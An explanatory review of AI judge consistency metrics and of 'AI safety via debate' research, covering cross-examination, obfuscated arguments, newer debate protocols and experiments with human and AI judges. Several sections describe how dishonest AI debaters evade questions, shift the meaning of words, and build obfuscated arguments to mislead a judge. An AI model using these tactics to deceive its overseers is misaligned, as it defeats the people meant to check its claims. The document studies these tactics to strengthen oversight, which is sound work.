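The second, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that we would have to change to make them all fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If p_ij is the verdict that a ranking implies, then

TOV = minimum, over all rankings, of the number of verdicts with y_ij ≠ p_ij

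The best score on both IPI and TOV is 0. The loop among A, B and C has an IPI of 0 because each verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. Its TOV is 2 because we have to reverse one preference in both orders to remove the loop.

The six answers in the easy set come from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are much closer in quality. The table shows some of the 13 general models that Feng and colleagues tested.

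| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.326 | 4.350 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.485 | 5.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.759 | 6.362 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.430 | 7.687 |

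Even the best judge changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs when their order was reversed. The paper's abstract also reports "nearly a quarter" for GPT-5, but its detailed results list 44 percent for GPT-5-Chat. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Each order was run only once, so the IPI also includes some of the random variation that would appear if the same order were rerun.

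Most of TOV comes from the same order effects that IPI measures, so it is mostly not a separate test of logic. Any ranking implies opposite values for y_ij and y_ji, so every pair that fails the IPI test needs at least one change, and TOV must be at least 15 times the IPI. On the hard set, that minimum is 6.54 out of 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat, which leaves very little for loops, and 3.75 out of 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

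Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which they call "situational preference". To test this, they had the judge write one rubric, or list of criteria, for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. This lowered the IPI by 16.1 percent and the TOV by 11.0 percent. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

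A rubric doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In Soumik's tests on LLMBar, a standard rubric of five criteria lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 66.5 to 58.5 percent and left Claude Sonnet 4's unchanged at 74.0. Asking Claude to reason step by step without the rubric raised its score to 87.0.

Training a model specifically to judge had a larger effect on consistency. On the hard set, this training improved M-Prometheus-7B's IPI from 0.815 to 0.528 and Skywork-Critic 8B's from 0.573 to 0.440. JudgeLRM-3B's IPI worsened from 0.687 to 0.757, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the model learned biases in its training data. None of the six trained judges was as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training.

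People were inconsistent too. Twenty graduate students had an IPI of 0.145 on a sample of the easy set, which would place them near the middle of the models, and 0.332 on the hard one, which would place them near the top. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so these figures also include disagreement between people and don't show how often one person would contradict their own earlier verdict.

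Asking for scores instead of a choice can also change the result. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two answers separately on the hard set, the ranking from its scores matched its direct choice only 32.5 percent of the time. Yagubyan similarly found that judges regularly picked a winner between answers whose average scores were almost the same, so a forced choice can make a negligible difference look real.

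### Repeatable and wrong

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same cases again. It also had the largest position bias and chose the correct answer on only 64.5 percent of JudgeBench items, where guessing would get about half. Its reruns were so similar partly because it kept favouring the answer in the same position.

A judge could pass every consistency test and still be unreliable. For example, a judge that ranked answers alphabetically by their first word would have an IPI and a TOV of 0, regardless of the answers' quality. As Feng and colleagues argue, TOV sets a minimum on a judge's errors, because contradictory verdicts can't all be right. TOV does not set a maximum, however. Across their 13 models, the more consistent judges made fewer errors, probably because more capable models are both more consistent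 and more accurate. If developers trained a judge only for consistency, it might become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

AI judges can make errors even when they are given the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small open models a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The best model, Phi-4, was right 89.55 percent of the time at temperature 0, and running it again would mostly reproduce the same mistakes. These solutions were not written to deceive the judge, and Roytburg and colleagues list susceptibility to deliberate manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI judges.

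Developers often run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average for a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. Taking the majority makes the verdict more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only in cases where the judge is right more often than wrong. If a judge gives the right answer about the Concorde in 40 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of 11 runs will be right only about 25 percent of the time.

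## Why should debate and cross-examination favour the truthful side?

If a judge gets a question wrong on most runs, running it again won't help. It needs information or an argument it would not have come up with alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting this from two AI systems that compete to convince the judge and may know far more than it does.

In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass.

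Any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or an invalid step. The opponent can win by showing the judge that flaw, whereas an honest argument need not have one. Irving and colleagues therefore conjecture that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong, because then Alice's failure to reply to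 Bob suggests that no good reply exists.

### From a long claim to one number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about the number of primes in a large range. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is too high, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

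| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge has only done some addition and checked one number. For a range of a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the true count at the start, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to point out.

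### What a simple judge could decide

To find out how far this idea extends, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. In the table, ∃x means "there is a move x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| Arrangement | Condition for a yes | Problems it can solve |
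|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One model offers x, and the judge checks it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A second model replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The models alternate for many moves | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting the primes in an exponentially large range and finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length produces the right answer.

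A second model can help the judge with the diagrams of statements that call each other false. If a diagram has a kernel, one model can display it and the judge can quickly check it, but no known method gives a short proof in every case that a diagram has no kernel. In a debate, one model can claim that there is none, and the other loses unless it produces one.

Optimal play is hard to achieve. Alice and Bob need to know the exact number of primes in every range, which takes enormous computation for large ranges. They must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could make claims that the opponent can't refute. Training must also lead to honest play that lasts. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. The opponent's skill also matters in practice. Elasky and colleagues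 found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The judge has less to do but must do it correctly. The last step may contain words the judge doesn't understand, or contradict something the judge already believes. People tend to rate an argument by whether it fits their beliefs instead of by its logic, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The judge must also rule against a debater for a single refuted point, even if the debater's other points still sound convincing. Otherwise, a debater caught lying could still win on those other points.

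### Shifting the meaning of a word

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried out debate with human debaters and judges. They used physics puzzles that confuse most people, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

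In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided questions, pretended not to understand them or diverted attention. Barnes and Christiano therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim, much like the splits in the prime-counting debate. Dishonest debaters responded by changing what their words meant.

Suppose a debater argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y, but X has two readings. The first is true but doesn't imply Y, and the second implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first reading when the opponent disputes that X is true, and the second when the opponent disputes that X implies Y.

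In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater needs three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is to let the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it wrote the claim. If the opponent asked the debater itself what "between" means, the debater could adapt its answer, because by then it knows which part of the argument is under attack. The copy doesn't know this. If it says that 5 is excluded, the opponent disputes the count of two, and if it says that 5 is included, the opponent objects to the double counting. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge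 the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge only reads the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

It is easy to return a language model, unlike a person, to an earlier state by deleting the later messages from its prompt. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. A debater whose copies always agree has in effect committed to every line of such a solution, and anyone can learn a particular line by asking a copy.

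Irving and colleagues had already seen in a small test that the honest side does better when the liar must commit to an answer. Debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4 percent otherwise.

Cross-examination could also hurt an honest debater whose answers vary by chance. Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer they like. If an honest model gives a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, and its answers are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten is wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The opponent could then present that answer as a contradiction. Making debaters quote the most common answer would largely prevent this.

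Barnes and Christiano also worry that a dishonest debater might give only evasive answers, although this would make the disputed claim hard for that debater to use later. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Each debater does best when its copies agree with one another but the opponent can't predict what they will say, and this could make training erratic.

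### Questioning without an opponent

*LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) uses cross-examination to find factual errors. One model makes a claim, and a second model asks it follow-up questions, looks for answers that contradict the claim, and then gives the verdict. Neither model argues for a rival answer. Because the first model isn't trying to win, the questions are meant to catch its honest mistakes rather than to stop it from changing its story.

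Cross-examination can expose a guess, because answers based on guesses often contradict each other. It is less useful against a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a model's answers wrongly describe the Concorde as being on a test flight, they may also state that there were no paying passengers on board, and a questioner without access to the facts would find no contradiction.

Later results for this kind of questioning are mixed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, had one model challenge another's answers to two sets of very difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others. The questioner did better when the other model was told to defend a wrong answer, and it rejected most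 of those defences.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that cross-examination had not solved. Bob won the prime-counting debate because he always knew which half contained the error. A liar can instead choose what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which must have a flaw somewhere, though neither debater can find it.

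Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take far more computation than the debaters have. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one, so must guess. Each time the chosen range is split further, the honest debater must guess again. The debate will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factor, where the dishonest debater's statement is true.

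The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the two apart, since every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the judge would have to check 500 at random for an even chance of finding it.

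Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. But they believe that for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument that would be hard to distinguish from an honest one. They conclude that the judge can essentially trust only claims that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This leaves out much of what experts know, since they often rely on experience that they can't break into a few steps for a layperson to check.

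### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one reply, a protocol in which Alice writes out her complete argument, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice could not use the RSA trick, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited resources. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For a long contract, people might need to read only a few sentences.

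People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which debaters estimate how likely people are to agree with a judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75 percent. If Bob objects, several people assess the study, and Alice wins if close to 75 percent of them agree with her. Overall, the honest debater wins at least 60 percent of the time, and taking the majority outcome of repeated debates raises that figure.

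In this version, the number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgments behind it. If changing the probability of every judgment by at most δ can change the probability of the final answer by at most K × δ, the number needed grows with K². An answer that any one of thousands of small judgments could change would therefore need a very large number of human judgments.

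The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. Its main limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate would also work for arguments far too long to write out and check.

### Making the opponent estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting a claim into parts but gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. She earns points if later estimates, or human judgment in the last round, show that Bob was wrong in the direction she named.

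Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the error in her argument. Now he gives each subclaim a 10 percent chance of being false, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. She can only pick a subclaim at random, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by just 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point, so she gains very little.

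Bob doesn't need to know the truth for this to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always produce estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth on average, without using much more computing power than she does. His extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice has to keep that number small.

The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can cast doubt on true subclaims as well. Her argument must therefore survive some uncertainty about its parts. The paper calls this condition ρ-stability, which has nothing to do with stable statements in revision semantics:

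P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the highest probability that any one subclaim is wrong, and the condition must hold however the errors are related to each other. For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. If we choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and Alice's claim is certain to become false, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

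By contrast, if an argument has 100 steps and all of them must be correct, one wrong step chosen at random ruins it. Each step has only a 1/100 chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 100. Prover-estimator debate saves a lot of work compared with checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it saves little work on arguments in which every step matters.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If she can't, or if every way of splitting her argument is too fragile, she may lose even though she is right. Bob can still defeat false arguments in these cases, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims, which is the less harmful mistake in training. An earlier version of the paper defined the condition differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

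### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a debate the judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, across the question and transcript, that the judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with s elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of each step, and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the step's result and its two inputs. The total is

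log₂ s + 3

which is 23 bits for a million steps. The same method can shorten any debate that a polynomial-time judge is able to decide, because Alice can write out the judge's own calculation and let Bob look for a mistake in it. The number of bits therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. For a million bits, this is about 20, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues give as roughly what a judge would need however complex the problem is. That is a little optimistic, since by their formula a calculation with a trillion steps could require 43, but this is still far fewer than a million.

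But reading a few bits is not the same as understanding a step, so these numbers don't directly show how much time a person would need. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The paper leaves open whether the judge could read as little if the debaters had realistic limits.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

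When a judge reads less, each thing it reads has more effect on its verdict. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can choose where to put her extra prime, so she puts it at 91. Bob correctly points to the wrong count after every split, which leads the judge to 91, where it rules for Alice. A judge that is wrong about only one number in a hundred could therefore get every such debate wrong, if Alice knows which number it is.

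A judge's occasional slips are easier to deal with than a fixed false belief, but guarding against them can mean rejecting true claims. Zhang and colleagues study a person who accepts a model's claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, only after it passes several checks. Suppose each check independently passes a faulty schedule 90 percent of the time and a sound one 99 percent of the time, because the person sometimes makes a mistake. The chance of passing 29 checks is then less than 5 percent for a faulty schedule (0.9²⁹), but only about 75 percent for a sound one (0.99²⁹). Adding more checks would catch more faulty schedules but also reject more sound ones.

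Repeating a check doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate allowed for random variation in human judgments but left open what happens when the judge is always wrong about certain questions. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that such systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse panel of judges could reduce the risk.

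The prime-counting debate shows why a panel needs diverse judges. If three judges each have a false belief about a different number, Alice can't find a number that two of them get wrong, so the majority is always right. But if all three think 91 is prime, the panel is no better than a single judge.

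## Do judges decide better after hearing AI systems debate?

Few real questions can be narrowed to a single number the way the prime-counting question was, and real judges may not check anything. Researchers therefore measure how often judges pick the right answer after a debate and compare that with their accuracy either without help or after consultancy. The first comparison shows whether the debate helped, and the second shows what the opponent added. If consultancy lowers the judge's accuracy, debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge no more accurate than without help.

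Up to 2024, the clearest gains came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories. Judges who hadn't read the stories chose correctly 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and more persuasive AI debaters, and a program checked the debaters' quotations against the text. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after consultancy and 88 percent after debate. The figures for AI judges were 48, 54 and 76 percent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On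 scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including six in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on those six the results were mixed when debate was compared with letting the judge answer alone.

### People reading about unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues also hid no text from their judges. For each of ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, they wrote ten pairs of rival statements. In each pair, one statement fits a true general belief and the other fits the opposite, false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

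Each participant picked one of two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Asking beforehand lets the researchers separate people the debate persuaded from people who already knew the answer. At the start, about half of each group held the true general belief and half held the false one.

In the debate group of 92 people, correct answers rose from 38 (41.3 percent) before the debate to 53 (57.6 percent) after it, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group of 80 people, they went from 41 (51.3 percent) to 39 (48.8 percent), which is no real change.

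The improvement is probably real, but the final accuracy is modest. If all 92 people had answered by tossing a coin, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of 53 or more right answers. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, and a final gap of 9 points between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

In two further groups, judges each read a debate alone before joining a panel. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48 to 59 percent, so 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

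Another group read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same subject. For example, someone might read about US policy and then answer the question about the Concorde crash. This group was right 58.4 percent of the time, almost the same as those who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction, and 58.4 percent was not significantly better than guessing.

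Judges who were more confident after reading a debate were right more often. In a larger sample, 61.3 percent of judges were right overall. Among the 28 percent who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75 percent were right. A system that referred less confident verdicts to someone else would therefore make fewer mistakes, but it would have to refer most of its cases.

### Why a single adviser can do harm

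Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar comparison of debate and consultancy, using claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued in both arrangements, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Over 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

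The consultancy sessions in which the consultant disagreed with the judge explain most of that result:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 51% |

The consultant misled 71 judges and corrected 62, even though it was more persuasive when it was right. The judges were right more often than wrong to begin with, so it had more opportunities to mislead them than to correct them.

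These losses depend on the rule that the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time. If the consultant had been right in 90 percent of sessions, and judges had switched answers at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would have risen from 61 to about 79 percent, well above what debate achieved.

The judge may not know how good the adviser is. When the adviser chose which answer to argue for in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, AI judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When it faced an opponent, they followed its wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often. People may have the same difficulty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were equally persuasive when arguing for truths and falsehoods if people were unsure of the answer, but that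 the falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Rahman and colleagues' adviser did better when arguing for the truth, perhaps because its sources mostly supported it.

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent and raised the sceptics' from 59.3 to 64.3 percent. The proceedings abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and puts debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

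People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always answered "50 percent" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

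### AI judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave eight AI judges the same 100 pairs of statements. In the simplest version, nobody told the judges what to believe. They picked a statement from each pair, read the debate and picked again, as the people had done.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | no |
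| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | yes |

The other two judges, small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, but not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgments through debate "but weaker AI models do not". The comparison is hard to interpret because the people and Claude started at different levels of accuracy, and switching answers at random would raise a low score but reduce a high one. If a judge learned nothing from the debate and switched its answer at random in one case out of five, starting at 41.3 percent like the people, its accuracy would rise to 44.8 percent, because more of its answers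 were wrong than right to begin with. If it started at 85.3 percent, like Claude, its accuracy would fall to 71.2 percent.

A judge that is already accurate before the debate also has less room to improve. GPT-5.2 could have gained at most 15 points, while the people could have gained 59. The ranking therefore depends on how we measure improvement. By the share of errors removed, GPT-5.2 improved more, with 37 percent fewer errors after the debate compared with 28 percent fewer for the people. However, GPT-5.2 made so few errors to begin with that its whole gain amounts to 11 answers out of 198.

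Carro and colleagues plausibly explain the high starting scores by suggesting that the facts were probably in the models' training data. A debate mainly gives a judge that can already answer correctly a well-written case for the wrong answer. Gemma's score fell to chance, which suggests that it stopped relying on the facts it had learned and could not identify the correct case.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and the small open models too far below them. This agrees with the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, but the human judges benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest. Without a separate measure of the gap, the explanation can fit almost any pattern of results, and Carro and colleagues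 call it tentative.

### Telling a judge what to believe

Researchers can give people and models the same starting point by making the models begin with false beliefs. Carro and colleagues did this through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt gave the judge the true general belief about the subject in half the runs and the false one in the other half. As expected, accuracy before the debate fell to between 50 and 54 percent for all five proprietary models.

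Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 percent, both significant gains. The other three barely changed. These averages hide large differences between judges with true and false instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4's results illustrate:

| Arrangement | Told the truth: right before → after (%) | Told a falsehood: right before → after (%) |
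|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| Consultancy | 92 → 75 | 11 → 21 |

With consultancy, accuracy in both groups moved towards 50 percent, as expected if the judge sometimes gave in to the consultant, whichever side the consultant took. With debate, both groups moved further towards the belief in their instructions. GPT-5.2 did the same. When its instructions contained the false belief, its accuracy dropped from 16.7 to 5.6 percent after the debate, so it chose the statement matching its instructions 94 percent of the time.

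That looks more like a model playing its assigned role better than like a person becoming more stubborn. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with one of the two general beliefs, so a judge told to hold one of those beliefs could use the debate to work out which statement fit its role. The prompt also asked judges to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been resolving a conflict between these two instructions rather than changing their beliefs.

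Experiments that instruct a judge to hold a belief can test whether an argument overcomes the instruction. Arguments sometimes did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with false instructions rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These experiments also allow a fair comparison of debate and consultancy, because the same judge starts from the same point in both. But they can't show whether debate would correct a mistake that a model makes on its own, because a model instructed to believe that supersonic airliners never existed has probably still learned that they did.

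Carro and colleagues also tried stronger methods on the three open models, but these didn't solve the problem. They gave the models a character with an age, a background and other personal details, and directly altered their internal activity to push them towards one belief. With the most effective combination, the models' first answers matched the intended belief 79 percent of the time. Whatever the method, the models lost 8 to 11 points of accuracy on average after the debate.

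Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged claims more accurately after debate when they gave it a persona based on the personal details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With a persona, it judged 78.5 percent of claims correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they did not. Without one, it judged 69.8 percent correctly, close to the human participants' 70.1 percent.

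In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the false general belief practically implies the wrong answer to each question. But a general opinion about whether masks work doesn't settle whether cloth masks filter less than surgical ones, the kind of claim Rahman and colleagues used. Their judges could therefore stay in character and still answer correctly. This doesn't explain why judges with a character should do better than judges without one. Accuracy after the debate also doesn't show how much the debate contributed, since GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers.

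### Questions that the judge cannot answer alone

A better test of debate uses questions that the judge gets wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two strong models very difficult multiple-choice questions from three exams. They kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker and answered only 19.6 percent of these questions correctly without help.

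In the debates, each model defended its own first answer for five turns. Jiang and colleagues compared this with double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from two models that never see each other's work. They also tried their own method, disagreement resolution, in which each model reads the other's argument, looks for the exact point on which they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns.

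| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6 |

Reading the debate helped these judges only by narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which was right. Picking between the two at random gives 50 percent accuracy, which accounts for all of the 30 points that debate seems to add to the judge's own accuracy. The judges did better when the models argued separately, so the exchange between the debaters may have confused them.

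Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of exam, judge and pair of models, largely because it left the judge little to decide. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore offered almost no protection when the models agreed on a wrong answer. As the last row shows, the procedure did slightly worse than trusting the better of the two models from the start, although a judge might not know which one that is.

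Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge's strength for one of their two pairs of models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges can apparently learn from watching two models attack each other's arguments, while weak judges do better when the models settle the matter themselves. Disagreement resolution assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer, an assumption that debate was designed to avoid.

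To study what a judge needs, Elasky and colleagues had judges assess solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A stronger model wrote each solution, and in the debates the judge also read a critic's opinion before accepting or rejecting the solution.

If most solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything will look accurate, so they scored the judges by macro-F1. For solutions that are really correct, the F1 score is

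F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

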